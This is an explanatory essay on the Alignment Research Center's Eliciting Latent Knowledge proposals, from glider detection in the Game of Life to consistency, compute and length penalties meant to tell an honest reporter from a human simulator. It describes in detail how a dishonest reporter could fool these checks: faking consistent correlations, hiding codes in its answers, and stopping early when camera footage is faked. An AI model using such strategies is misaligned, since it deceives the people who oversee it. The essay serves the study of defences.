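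Christiano and colleagues make a similar argument about running time. To confirm that an object is present, the translator has to match every cell in the object's pattern, so its work grows in proportion to the pattern's size. The simulator mostly has to check the counts against possible object histories. They assume that people who deal with larger objects also use coarser counts, so the simulator's work grows more slowly.

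However, the number of live cells is a poor guide to the length of a description. "A block every four cells, in 1,000 rows of 1,000" describes a still pattern of four million live cells in one line. The translator would need hardly anything extra to describe a large object with such a short description. A pattern with few live cells can also need a long description. According to *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders*, enthusiasts completed a design in November 2022 that can build any constructible Life pattern from only 15 gliders, which have 75 live cells in total. The gaps between the gliders encode what to build, and *Everything in Conway's Game of Life can be constructed from 15 gliders* (2022) reports that these distances are numbers millions of binary digits long.

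ARC's argument therefore needs patterns that are irregular as well as large. One can be made by putting either a block or a tub in each of a million boxes of three by three cells, with two empty rows or columns between neighbouring boxes. No cell in the gaps touches more than one box, so the boxes don't affect each other, and every arrangement stays still with exactly four million live cells. There are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 arrangements, and almost all of them take about a million bits to describe. For the humans, any of them would be a single row in the table, listed as still and having four million cells. If one particular arrangement kept turning up and the humans gave it a name, the translator would need about a million bits to specify it, but the simulator would not.

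If the humans would use the object's name for any arrangement with a block or a tub in each box, the translator only has to check each box for one or the other, and the program for that is short. The program has to be long only if they mean one exact arrangement, as the appendix assumes when it treats each object the humans recognize as one precise pattern of cells.

A translator might also store a few facts about a pattern, instead of the pattern itself, and search for something that fits them. Christiano and colleagues discuss this for a predictor that reasons about quarks. A diamond is a configuration of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the earth's mantle, and those facts may be enough to identify it. For type D, "five live cells, moving one cell diagonally every four steps" might be enough. Such a description can stay short however large the object is, but the search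 may take a long time, which would offset some of the benefit of a shorter translator. Eppstein (2000), in *Searching for Spaceships*, found a spaceship that moves two cells every seven steps by searching a space of 2^126 states, about 8.5 × 10^37.

A search for a function that agrees with what people know could also find the human simulator, since it agrees with what people know too. The search therefore needs a set of candidates that excludes the simulator. This is easy in Life, where we already know what form the answer takes and can allow only fixed patterns of cells. Christiano and colleagues hope that a system could learn a suitable set of candidates in other cases, but they aren't sure that such a set exists.

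The claim about running time has a different weakness, because it compares how fast the two programs' running times grow but ignores how long they are to begin with. Taken literally, the simulator's program goes through every object history the humans can imagine. With only 100 locations, each empty or holding one of the seven types, there are 8^100 possibilities for a single moment, or about 2 × 10^90. A translator would need patterns with a comparable number of cells to be slower. At realistic sizes, the simulator can be faster only if human inference has a much quicker method than listing every possible history.

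### Gliders without a known pattern

In the appendix, the translator can look up which cells make up each object. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, which Christiano wrote in December 2022, describes scientists in a Life world who don't have that information. They have two single-cell sensors, 25 cells apart along a diagonal. Each sensor fires at every step in which its cell is alive. The scientists see only these signals and don't know the rules.

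Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the two were independent, the first would fire and the second follow exactly 100 steps later on 0.0001% of steps. The scientists observe this sequence on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. They guess that something travels from one sensor to the other, and they call it a glider without knowing that it consists of five live cells. A real glider would take 100 steps to travel between the sensors, since it needs four to move one cell diagonally.

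The scientists train a model to predict the readings of the two sensors, and it reproduces the coincidence that the second sensor often fires 100 steps after the first. In the example, the model fills a large grid at random with 10% live cells, runs Life for 1,000 steps and outputs the readings at the two sensors. The scientists then search inside the model for the cause of the coincidence.

A very crude argument is to treat all cells as independent at every step. This correctly gives 5% of cells alive after one step, but its estimate of about 0.75% after two steps is too low because neighbouring cells are no longer independent by then. It also can't explain the coincidence, because it treats the sensors as unrelated. Adding the possibility of a glider improves the argument a great deal. The starting grid contains a glider with a probability of about 0.004% per cell. If the glider is on the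 right diagonal and nothing gets in its way, it passes the first sensor and then, 100 steps later, the second. This raises the estimated rate of coincidences to about 0.004%, which is still less than half of what the scientists observe but far above the rate for independent sensors.

This explanation refers to specific events in the model's computation, in which a glider appears and nothing blocks it. When the sensors fire 100 steps apart in a new case, a program can check whether those events took place, without anyone having to look at the grid and recognize an object. The Alignment Research Center is tentatively optimistic that a similar check is possible for more complicated explanations, but doesn't know whether it is possible in general.

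The sensors may sometimes fire 100 steps apart for a reason other than a glider. In the post's example, an acorn, a small pattern that keeps expanding, occasionally sets off both sensors. Acorns account for 0.01% of the correlation and gliders for the other 99.99%. The scientists might require an explanation to account for at least 99.9% of the correlation in the training data. If any explanation meets that standard without covering a new case, they flag the case as possibly not a glider. They would flag an acorn, because an explanation that leaves out acorns still accounts for 99.99% of the correlation. Christiano had earlier hoped to use only the simplest explanation, but came to think this wouldn't always work.

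If the same rule applied to the humans' type A, whether it flagged a tub would depend on how common tubs are. If one Stable object in 20 has four cells, blocks make up only 91% of the still four-cell remnants. An explanation without tubs would then miss the 99.9% threshold, and the rule would accept a tub as an A. If only one in 20,000 has four cells, blocks make up 99.99%, and the rule would flag the tub. The appendix's translator outputs "no A" in both cases because someone has specified that A means the block.

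The rule can also reject real gliders. A glider gun is a pattern that repeatedly emits gliders, and intuitively those gliders cause the coincidence in the usual way. But the explanation from training includes a glider forming by chance in the starting grid, so it doesn't cover gliders from a gun. The scientists could add labelled examples of guns if they had any, but guns might appear only in worlds with complex AI systems, which could also tamper with the sensors and fool whoever writes the labels. The Alignment Research Center considers this a potentially serious problem, because a method that flags everything unusual could be useful but would not solve the original problem. It tentatively suggests looking for the latest common cause of both signals, which would be the glider in flight, however it formed, but it isn't sure this will work.

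Searching for an explanation that leaves out the new case can also lead the scientists to flag every case. Every new case has some feature that was rare in training, such as a particular combination of live and dead cells far from the sensors. An explanation limited to cases without that feature would still account for nearly all of the training data but not for the new case. The post suggests two ways to avoid this. If the explanation's argument never uses the restriction, the scientists might count it as covering the excluded cases too. Or they could fix a single explanation and consider only parts of it, hoping that none of the parts contains such a restriction.

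By the end of the post, Christiano wants to look inside an AI for whatever normally produces the correlations that people have noticed, and he no longer thinks a particular configuration of atoms is a plausible thing to look for. In one of his cases, a glider passes the first sensor and crashes into debris, and the crash immediately produces a new glider that heads towards the second sensor. The appendix's translator would find five cells in the right pattern at the second sensor and report a D there. Under the later approach, a glider does not explain the coincidence between the sensors, because no single glider travelled from one to the other.

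## A hidden memory fault: how human inference shows in the answers

The search for what produces the glider coincidence takes place inside the AI. A year earlier, Christiano and colleagues had considered a check that needs only the reporter's answers. People would find each of the human simulator's answers reasonable when reading it alone. But the simulator works out each answer separately, without making its accounts of different situations consistent. People could therefore run the predictor on many inputs and look for patterns across the answers.

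The simplest pattern involves two inputs. When Christiano compared his two maps, he noticed that the human simulator reports a clumsy hack but misses a slightly better one. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews the 197 entries to its contest, describes a prize-winning penalty by Sam Marks based on a similar idea. In its example, a thief puts a screen in front of the camera that plays a film of the undisturbed room. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and so on, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. The direct translator describes the ninth and tenth attempts almost identically, while the human simulator reports the diamond missing on the first nine attempts and safe on the tenth.

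The proposed penalty applies to a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little. But a predictor might store its model of the world as a list of sentences, where inserting the word "not" is a small change that greatly alters the meaning. The answers of the direct translator, which is the honest reporter, would then change a lot too, and it could be penalized.

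Another check counts how often two answers occur together.

### A plan that accesses memory

In this example, a robber always tries to take the diamond. Over some range of plans, the vault stops him 1% of the time, and 1% of the time it tampers with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond looks safe in both cases, or about 2% of the time.

Some of the plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. This property, X, looks innocuous, but it can corrupt neighbouring locations, which is a first step towards corrupting the camera. The predictor's net includes this mechanism and gives tampering a probability of 49% when a plan has property X. People can notice X, perhaps only with a lot of work, but they don't see its significance, so the human net keeps the probability of tampering at 1%. Both nets give a successful defence a probability of 1%, with or without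 X.

Write T for tampering, D for a successful defence, and L for a diamond that looks safe, which happens whenever T or D does. If T and D are independent in both nets, then

P_AI(L | X) = 1 − 0.51 × 0.99 = 0.4951

P_H(L | X) = 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199

Christiano and colleagues round these to 50% and 2%.

The direct translator reports the predictor's own probabilities, which are 49% for tampering, 1% for a defence and 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.49% for both. The simulator starts from the video. If the video shows a theft, the human concludes that neither T nor D happened. If the diamond looks safe, she infers that at least one of them did, and since she thought them equally likely beforehand, she gives each a probability of 0.01 / 0.0199, or 50.25%. She gives both together 0.0001 / 0.0199, or 0.50%. The simulator multiplies these by the predictor's probability that the diamond will look safe:

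P_simulator(T | X) = 0.4951 × 0.5025 = 0.249, and the same for D

P_simulator(T and D | X) = 0.4951 × 0.0050 = 0.0025

| Given X | Tampering only | Defence only | Both | Neither | Correlation of T and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, before any video | 0.99% | 0.99% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 0 |
| Direct translator | 48.51% | 0.51% | 0.49% | 50.49% | 0 |
| Human simulator | 24.63% | 24.63% | 0.25% | 50.49% | −0.32 |

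The last column is the usual correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables:

(P(T and D) − P(T) × P(D)) / √(P(T) × (1 − P(T)) × P(D) × (1 − P(D)))

If the simulator's two answers were independent, it would report both events on 0.249 × 0.249, or 6.2%, of inputs with property X. It reports both on only 0.25%. The gap comes from explaining away, as with the burglar alarm. Nothing in the vault makes tampering and defence this unlikely to occur together.

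Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% as the simulator's probability of both, which appears to be a slip. That is the human's probability after she has seen a safe-looking diamond. In a footnote, they get the simulator's 25% for tampering by multiplying 50% by the 50% chance that the diamond looks safe. The same step turns 0.5% into 0.25%. The correlation is about −0.3 with either number, so their argument still holds.

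### When the correlation appears

The calculation has a general form. Let r be the predictor's probability that the diamond looks safe, given X, divided by the human's. For every state in which the diamond looks safe, the simulator's probability is r times the one the human held before the video. With t and d for her prior probabilities of tampering and defence, the simulator gives r × t, r × d, and r × t × d for both, so

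P(T and D) − P(T) × P(D) = r × t × d × (1 − r)

This is negative if r is above 1 and positive if r is below 1. Here r is about 25. Suppose people believed that some harmless property made tampering 49% likely, while the predictor gave it a probability of 1%. The simulator's answers would then have a correlation of about +0.07.

If r is exactly 1, the correlation vanishes. This happens over the whole range of plans, because the diamond looks safe 2% of the time in both nets. Averaged over all plans, the simulator and the translator each give 1% for tampering, 1% for a defence and 0.01% for both. The difference between them shows up only among plans with property X. These make up at most about 2% of the total, since 49% of plans with X involve tampering, compared with only 1% of all plans.

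Treating tampering and defence as independent is a simplification, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. If the vault had the resources to do either but not both, the translator's answers would have a correlation of −0.10, and the simulator's would have a correlation of −0.33 if the human knew about this limit. They claim that the simulator's correlation is always more negative than the translator's when people underestimate how often the diamond looks safe. This claim is slightly too strong. If X made tampering and defence 49% likely each, and only one could happen, the translator's correlation would be −0.96, while the simulator's would be −0.95 if the human still thought the two were independent.

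### Turning the pattern into a penalty

During training, developers would pick a set of properties to test, draw many inputs, run the predictor on each and have the reporter answer questions about the result. They would count how often each combination of answers came up. A person would then judge how implausible those frequencies would be if the reporter were honest. The ARC pseudocode multiplies this implausibility score by 0.1 and adds it as a penalty to the ordinary loss for wrong answers.

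For the memory fault, the test covers four yes-or-no properties: whether the plan has X, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe, and whether it looks safe. The developers first use the frequencies of the 16 combinations to check whether, given X, the diamond looks safe more or less often than people expect. It looks safe far more often, so a human simulator should produce a negative correlation between tampering and safety, and the developers penalize that correlation. If the diamond looked safe less often than people expected, they would penalize a positive correlation instead.

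Suppose X holds for 2% of plans and the developers draw 10,000 of them. About 200 will have X. Among these, the direct translator will report tampering in about 98, a successful defence in two, and both in one. The simulator will report each in about 50 and will hardly ever report both, whereas independent answers would give about 12 cases of both. This assumes that the simulator samples each answer from the human's posterior. In practice, someone has to notice X before anyone can test for it. The developers would also want a way to find plans with X faster than by random draws, and a way to search for revealing tests. Christiano and colleagues leave both methods open.

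They hope that such tests would make dishonesty require much more computation. To pass, a reporter has to consider how its answer will look next to its answers on other inputs, without knowing which inputs the developers will compare. They draw an analogy with complexity theory, where a powerful but untrustworthy prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a claim. A single prover can work out the most convincing reply to each question. Two provers who can't communicate must give consistent answers without knowing what the verifier asked the other, and in general they can't work out how to do this even in exponential time, so honesty is the best policy for a much wider class of problems.

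With such a penalty, the theorem that Friedl and colleagues proved for flawless feedback would also no longer apply, because it assumes that training does not favor one agent over another that is equally capable.

### Hiding the correlation

The breaker replies with a reporter that plays what Christiano and colleagues call the "look consistent game". It starts with the human simulator's probabilities for the current input. It then searches for triples of properties (X, Y, Z) where X holds for this input and human inference would leave a strong correlation between Y and Z. When it finds one, it shifts its probabilities to push the correlation the other way, without changing what they imply about the video. It repeats this for enough triples that the reduction in penalties outweighs the loss from departing from the simulator's answers.

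With the memory fault, when the diamond looks safe and the plan has X, the human simulator reports both tampering and a successful defence 0.5% of the time. The cheating reporter raises this to about 17% and divides the rest equally between tampering alone and defence alone. Over all inputs with X, it reports tampering 29% of the time, a defence 29% of the time, and both 8.4% of the time. Since 8.4% is 0.29 × 0.29, the two answers are no longer correlated. The diamond looks safe exactly as often as before. But the answers are still badly wrong. The predictor gives tampering a 49% probability, and the reporter's answers include successful defences 29 times as often as the predictor's probabilities imply.

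This reporter may even score better than an honest one. Suppose again that the vault can only tamper or defend, so that the honest reporter's answers have a correlation of −0.10. A penalty on negative correlations would then apply to the honest reporter but not to this one. Ideally the honest reporter would have the lowest possible penalty, but that is hard to ensure when the people who define consistency have systematic errors in their own net. Christiano and colleagues write that they have very little idea whether this is fatal to the approach.

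### The cost of cheating

The penalty could still work if cheating took more computation than translating, because developers can combine it with a penalty on running time. Most of the cheat's computation involves only the human's net, and takes negligible time compared with running a large enough predictor. But to hide the correlation for X, the reporter also has to know whether the diamond looks safe more or less often than people expect, and the obvious way to learn this is to run the predictor on several inputs with X.

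Christiano and colleagues suggest a shortcut that uses a model of intermediate size. Suppose the human's net has size N, the intermediate model has size 2N, and the predictor's net has size 10^12 × N. Where the intermediate model's answer differs from that of the human's net, the human is probably wrong, so the reporter can use the difference to find the direction of the error. If the compute needed to run a model is proportional to its size, a thousand runs of the intermediate model take 2,000N, which is one 500-millionth of the compute needed to look once at everything in the predictor's net. For this test, the intermediate model only has to predict that about half the plans with X end in a safe-looking video. It doesn't need to represent where the diamond is, or even how the memory fault works.

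The breaker is free to assume that a suitable intermediate model exists, but the model has to cover every error the developers might test for. If the developers concentrated on errors that only the full predictor reveals, the shortcut would fail. But if the tests were few, the reporter could still memorize the right correction for each one during training.

Christiano and colleagues call the cheating strategy a rough sketch, and say that a proper refutation would require writing out both the checks and the cheat and verifying that the cheat gets a low loss. They suspect that some way to cheat always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. In practice, people also choose between equally consistent stories using other preferences, for example for simple models that have worked before. Christiano and colleagues are less sure that cheating always takes little computation.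 They call that part of their argument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some consistency check gives direct translation a large computational advantage.

The tests might be useful even if a bad reporter can pass them. If passing forced the reporter to work out the direct translation internally and use it together with other tricks, developers might be able to extract the translation and discard the tricks. Christiano and colleagues think improved penalties could plausibly achieve this, but put the chance below 50%.

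Experiments with language models confirm that consistent answers can be wrong, though their consistency checks are much simpler than the test for X. One task in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) was to predict the gender of blog authors from their writing. The check was that anyone who ranks A above B must not also rank B above A. Human labels passed it perfectly but were right only 60% of the time on the test set. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of getting true answers from a model without labels for the task. One method searches inside the model for a signal that gives opposite, confident scores to a claim and its denial. When the prompt asked whether public statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead.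 Scores based on political leaning can pass the same check as scores based on truth, and political leaning was apparently the more prominent feature inside the model. Canavan and colleagues did not study more sophisticated consistency properties, so their results don't settle whether a test like the one for X would work.

### The predictor's state as a random seed

Several contestants proposed a reward instead of a penalty. The human simulator always gives the same answers for the same video, while the translator's answers may differ. Developers could therefore reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

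The Alignment Research Center rejects this because a reporter could use the predictor's state as a random seed, the arbitrary number a computer uses to generate random-looking choices. The reporter would compute the human's posterior from the video, as the simulator does. It would then use the predictor's state to pick one of the worlds the human considers possible, and answer as if that world were the real one.

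In the memory example, the reporter might read four digits from somewhere in the predictor's state, regardless of what they represent. When the diamond looks safe and the plan has X, it could report tampering alone for 0000 to 4974, a successful defence alone for 4975 to 9949, and both for 9950 to 9999. A different state often produces a different answer, as the reward requires, but the answer has nothing to do with what happened to the diamond.

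This reporter may even earn a higher reward than the honest translator. Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. For safe-looking videos with X, the translator reports tampering alone 98% of the time, so its answers have an entropy of only 0.16 bits, compared with 1.04 bits for the random-seed reporter's. The random-seed reporter is also simpler and faster than the translator whenever the human simulator is, because reading a few digits adds almost nothing. ARC had already published cases in which the simulator is simpler and faster, so it gave the best of these proposals an honourable mention but no prize.

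The test for strange correlations would catch this reporter. Over many inputs with X, it reports tampering 25% of the time, a defence 25% of the time and both 0.25% of the time, matching the simulator's probabilities. But the reporter could pass the test by reserving 17% of the four-digit numbers for "both", which is the cheating strategy again.

Other contestants wanted the variation to carry useful information. They would train a second AI to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers, and reward the reporter when the guesses were good. A random seed might not help here, because working backwards from the answers to the state could be too hard for the second AI. But a reporter could hide a code in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. Twenty unrelated yes-or-no details can encode about a million different messages.

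Some entries limited the phrasing and added consistency constraints, so that the reporter could no longer make up each detail independently. It would then have to encode its message by choosing a whole world that fits what people can see. In ARC's extreme example, the reporter uses answers about events on the dark side of the moon, which have no bearing on any other answer. Developers could exclude such questions, but whenever tampering is possible, the video leaves many relevant details open, including whether tampering took place. A reporter rewarded for putting more information in its answers would use that answer for its code too. ARC gave these entries prizes because it is not clear that a reporter could always compute such a code efficiently.

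### Why the answers are consistent

The idea that probably excited Christiano and colleagues most was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to still be there after 11. The direct translator's answers fit this expectation because something in the predictor links the two facts, perhaps just a strong connection between two artificial neurons, while the human simulator's answers fit it because the simulator searches for stories in which diamonds stay put. If developers could trace the reason, they could prefer a reporter whose consistency comes from the predictor, and the reason would be harder for a dishonest reporter to fake than the answers. Christiano and colleagues admitted that they had no good account of what a reason is.

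The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the idea without the consistency tests. As with the gliders, the test is whether the normal reason for a regularity also holds in a new case. Here the regularity is that the diamond continues to look safe. A plan that keeps the diamond on screen by corrupting the camera's memory should fail this test, even if nobody has noticed that the plan has property X.

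## A very large predictor: the cost of translating and of simulating

The cheating reporter and the random-seed reporter both rely on the assumption that copying human inference is easier than translating. Whether that is true depends on the predictor. Christiano and colleagues imagine the predictor's net growing while the human's net stays the same, and ask how the difficulty of copying and of translating changes.

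The costs matter because developers can add a penalty to what training minimizes:

total loss = loss on the answers + λ × penalty

Here λ is a positive number that weights the penalty. With error-free labels the two reporters tie on the first term, so even a small λ gives the one with the smaller penalty a lower total loss. If training finds the minimum, it will therefore find whichever reporter is shorter, faster, or lower on whatever other measure the penalty uses. The Alignment Research Center suspects that developers will need a penalty that depends on how the reporter works inside, because better data alone probably can't separate the two.

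### Penalizing length

A description of the simulator has to include the human's net, an inference method, and a way to get the observations from the predictor's state. None of these has to get longer as the predictor gets larger, since the predictor already outputs the video. The translator doesn't need the human's probability tables, but it does need a function for each human concept that finds the concept in the predictor's variables.

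Suppose, for illustration, that the simulator takes 60,000 bits to describe: 50,000 for the human's net, 8,000 for inference and 2,000 for the observations. If the translator covers 20 concepts at b bits each, it is shorter than the simulator when b is below 3,000.

| Bits per concept | Translator | Simulator | Shorter reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10,000 | 60,000 | translator |
| 2,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | translator |
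| 3,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | neither |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 60,000 | simulator |
| 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 60,000 | simulator |

For a modest predictor, a penalty on length therefore does what the builder wants. Developers can apply one in many ways, such as stopping training early or penalizing large parameters, but Christiano and colleagues think essentially all of them fail when the breaker makes the predictor's net so large, and so unlike the human's, that each translation function becomes very long. In their example, someone asks how many people are in a room, and the predictor models the room using low-level physics. Its variables might describe rigid bodies, molecules, atoms or fields, and each layer between those variables and people makes the translation function more complicated. If every layer added 1,000 bits to each of the 20 functions, the translator would be shorter than the simulator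 when there were two layers, but longer when there were four.

They concede that the example isn't very realistic and that physics has a limited number of layers. But other kinds of mismatch could have the same effect, and the inner workings of existing neural networks already look complex enough to require a long translation function. A large number of variables doesn't make the function long by itself. If a predictor with trillions of variables always kept the diamond's location in the same one, the function would be short, just as a repeating pattern in the Game of Life has a short description however many cells it fills.

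Developers could try to favor the translator by training a separate reporter for a single question. The translator's length would then be b instead of 20b, while the simulator would still need most of the human's net to work out one answer. With the numbers above, the crossover moves from 3,000 bits per concept to nearly 60,000. One trustworthy answer would be useful, since developers could then require a more general reporter to agree with it. But the breaker only has to choose a predictor that is 20 times as hard to translate, and the model sets no upper limit on that difficulty.

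Several prize-winning entries in the contest tried to avoid penalizing the translator's full length all at once. They would train a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and penalize only the change from one reporter to the next. If each new predictor adds 50 bits per concept, updating the translator takes 1,000 bits, while replacing it with a simulator takes up to 60,000. An honest reporter could then stay honest long after the simulator had become shorter overall. In its review of the entries, the Alignment Research Center replies that a predictor may acquire a completely new way of forecasting. For example, a predictor that tracked gliders in the Game of Life might also begin to track cells. The predictor can introduce the new method gradually, by giving it little weight at first, but a translator for that method needs its full length from the start. If that length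 is 100,000 bits, adding a human simulator for the new method takes fewer bits. The result could be a reporter that translates whatever the old method represents and simulates a human for the rest.

### Penalizing computing time

A penalty on running time seems to favour the translator too. The simulator has to run inference in the human's net to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look the answer up in the predictor's posterior.

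In a very large net, however, looking something up can take a long time. The Alignment Research Center's contest rules include a case in which each human variable depends on a fixed share of the predictor's variables, regardless of the predictor's size. If the predictor has 10^13 variables and the share is 1%, the translator has to read 10^11 values for a single answer. A simulator that always needed 10^9 steps would be about 100 times as fast.

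The simulator's running time can vary, though, because inferring a video's causes can be very hard. The predictor had to solve such problems to make its forecast, and the translator can reuse the results, while the simulator has to repeat the inference from the video in the human's net. Christiano and colleagues think this difference in computation might grow with the predictor, which would give the translator a lasting advantage.

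A reader of the Alignment Research Center's contest page asked whether reusing the predictor's work would make the translator shorter as well as faster. In the two-net model it doesn't, because the translation functions already take the finished posterior as input. Their length comes from the code needed to specify where in the posterior the diamond is.

The breaker replies that the training questions may not require much inference. Nobody expects exact inference about the whole world to be feasible. If someone shows the camera an encrypted message, for instance, no reporter can be expected to decipher it. But the simulator only has to match the labels, so only the difficulty of inference on the training questions matters. The predictor probably couldn't answer a question based on strong encryption either, in which case the translator would have nothing to look up.

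An invented example shows how narrow the useful range is. A human operator writes a program that opens a back door, out of the camera's view, and also dims the lights. She encrypts the program before loading it into the vault. She can label the question "Is the back door open?" because she wrote the program, but an observer would have to find the key. A 30-bit key has about a billion possible values. If testing each one takes 1,000 steps, the simulator needs about 10^12 steps to try them all, ten times as many as the translator needs. If the predictor has already found the key to forecast the lights, the translator can answer this question with less computation than the simulator. With a 128-bit key, neither reporter can answer. If the predictor's net were 100 times as large, translation would take 10^13 steps, more than trying every 30-bit key, and the translator would lose its advantage.

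The simulator could also take a shortcut by reading only the key from the predictor's state, decrypting the program, and doing everything else in the human's net. Christiano and colleagues therefore want hard questions that translating is an efficient way to answer, and for which no other change to the simulator would save even more time.

### Penalizing variables that come late

The simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. The predictor infers that a thief will take the diamond before it computes what the camera will show. Developers could let the reporter choose which of the predictor's variables to read, and penalize it for all the computation used to produce them. They would also have to penalize the reporter's own computation, since otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest without penalty.

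Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a robber who puts a fake screen in front of the camera, steals the diamond and leaves. Much later, the screen rips, and anyone watching can tell that something is wrong. The translator can answer "no, the diamond is gone" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip, because the human's answer depends on it.

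In the breaker's counterexample, the order is reversed. A very competent robber first tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond whatever happens. He will steal the diamond only if he can do it without being detected. When he tampers with the camera, it is still undecided whether he will take the diamond, but it is certain that people will believe he didn't. A reporter that stops as soon as it can predict what people will believe therefore answers "the diamond is safe" without reading the variables for the theft.

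Such a reporter can be honest nearly all the time. It looks for an argument that the diamond will be in the room or that the human will believe it is, and stops when it finds either. Suppose the predictor works in ten stages, each requiring 1,000 units of computation. Tampering appears at stage 3, the diamond's fate at stage 8 and the finished video at stage 10. The translator reads up to stage 8 and uses 8,000 units per question. The other reporter does the same but uses 10 more units to look for a reason to stop early. In 100 of 10,000 training questions, a robber fakes the feed but then abandons the theft, so the diamond is safe. On these questions, the reporter stops at stage 3 and uses 5,000 fewer units, which lowers its average over all questions by 50 units. It therefore uses an average of 8,000 + 10 − 50 = 7,960 units per question. It matches every label and has a lower penalty than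 the translator, but when a robber fakes the feed and does steal the diamond, it reports that the diamond is safe.

The tampering could come from the vault's own search instead of a robber. The search could pick a plan that fakes the feed early because such a plan makes this reporter say the diamond will be safe.

A reader of the Alignment Research Center's contest page objected that this story requires tampering in the training data. Keeping tampering out of the data would be much easier than solving the whole problem. But a reporter could also learn the shortcut on nights without tampering. Suppose the vault lowers the diamond into a safe beneath the floor, out of the camera's view, and it stays there until morning. The person watching is sure the diamond is still there, and nothing the camera shows later will change her mind. The predictor can work out that she will stay sure well before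 it has computed everything that might happen to the safe, so stopping early gives the right answer with less computation.

Some contestants proposed making the reporter read the same small set of variables every time it answers a given question, so that it can't stop early. The Alignment Research Center objects that a predictor may have no fixed place for a fact. If it stores its model of the world as a list of sentences, the position of "the diamond is in the van" depends on what it worked out first. A reporter limited to a few fixed positions would often miss the sentence. Others suggested training many reporters, each able to read only a random part of the predictor's state, hoping that some parts would be enough for translating but not for simulating. But if the simulator needs far fewer variables than the translator, nearly every part that is enough for translating will also be enough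 for simulating.

### Penalizing reporters that work with many predictors

A translator is like a dictionary for one particular predictor. To tell whether a diamond is in the room, it might check whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal. In a predictor that used those variables for something else, the same check would give nonsense. The simulator only has to find the video, so it would work with any predictor that represented videos in the same way.

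Christiano and colleagues suggest using this difference by adding the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with to the penalty on length. If a reporter works with 2^k predictors, it takes k more bits to specify which is the real one. The total penalty is therefore the number of bits needed to describe the reporter, plus the number needed to describe the predictor once the reporter is known. A long translator can make up for its length because it contains a lot of information about the predictor.

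To continue with the invented numbers, suppose each translation function takes 4,000 bits, so the translator takes 80,000 bits and is longer than the simulator. The predictor takes 1,000,000 bits to describe. Suppose also that knowing the translator shortens this description by 70,000 bits, while knowing the simulator shortens it by only 10,000.

| Reporter | Its length | Bits still needed for the predictor | Total |
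|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 80,000 | 930,000 | 1,010,000 |
| Human simulator | 60,000 | 990,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Simulator with a copy of the predictor | 1,060,000 | 0 | 1,060,000 |

The translator now wins. The last row shows the breaker's attempt to defeat the penalty with a reporter that stores a copy of the predictor. Before each answer, this reporter checks a random piece of the predictor against the copy. If they differ, it gives a nonsense answer, and otherwise it simulates the human. It therefore works with exactly one predictor, and the checks take very little time, but storing the copy makes the reporter too long to win here.

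The result changes if the predictor has a short description despite its enormous net, as in the Game of Life. If the predictor's rules take 5,000 bits, the memorizing reporter takes 65,000 bits in total. The translator still takes at least 80,000, because it can't save more bits than the predictor's description contains. The penalties on length and computing time can also fail with a predictor like this, because its net is still enormous and each translation function may be long.

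Nobody can count all the predictors that a reporter works with, so the ARC pseudocode uses a search to estimate how many there are. It starts from the real predictor and looks for a simpler one that still lets the reporter give answers a person would find plausible. The simpler the replacement, the less the reporter depends on the real predictor and the larger the penalty. The plausibility test has to be strict, because otherwise a predictor that ruled out anything interesting ever happening could pass with almost any reporter. Christiano and colleagues would therefore also check conditional probabilities, such as how often diamonds stay put.

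Two contestants wanted to penalize even a reporter that works with only one predictor, if a small change would make it work with many. Deleting the check from the memorizing reporter would be such a change. The Alignment Research Center answers that the reporter could be scrambled so that it still runs correctly but is very hard to modify. Removing the check might then be as hard as learning a human simulator from scratch.

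### Making the predictor think in the human's net

All four penalties apply to the reporter, after the predictor is finished. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, proposed changing the predictor's training instead, so that the predictor would need a translation to forecast well. Part of its computation would have to take place in the human's net.

Suppose the predictor has 900 steps to make a forecast. It works by itself for the first 300. A component called the encoder then writes the predictor's current state into a copy of the human's net, which runs human inference for 300 steps. A decoder returns the results to the predictor, which uses the last 300 steps to finish the forecast. To answer a question, the encoder writes the final state into the human's net again, and the reporter reads the answer from there. Training adjusts every part except the human's net.

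An encoder that simulated the human would waste the middle 300 steps, because it would have to compute the video first, and the human's net would then only infer what a person would conclude from it. A faithful encoder could set the human's net to represent a robber in the corridor. The net could then infer what he is likely to do next, and the predictor could use the result in its forecast. If this improves the forecast, ordinary training for accuracy would favour a faithful encoder. The reporter would also have an easier task, because it would only have to read a net of fixed size that already contains the concepts in the question.

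Turner assumes that developers have a perfect simulation of the person who labels the data, and that it makes sense to run either net for longer. A better translation must also be able to improve the forecast, which is impossible if the predictor can already forecast every training video perfectly without the human's net. The encoder might be faithful when the predictor needs help but dishonest when someone asks a question. To prevent this, Turner would vary the times at which the human's net takes over. He would also run that net a little longer before the reporter reads it, so that the encoder couldn't plant an answer that wouldn't hold up if the net kept running.

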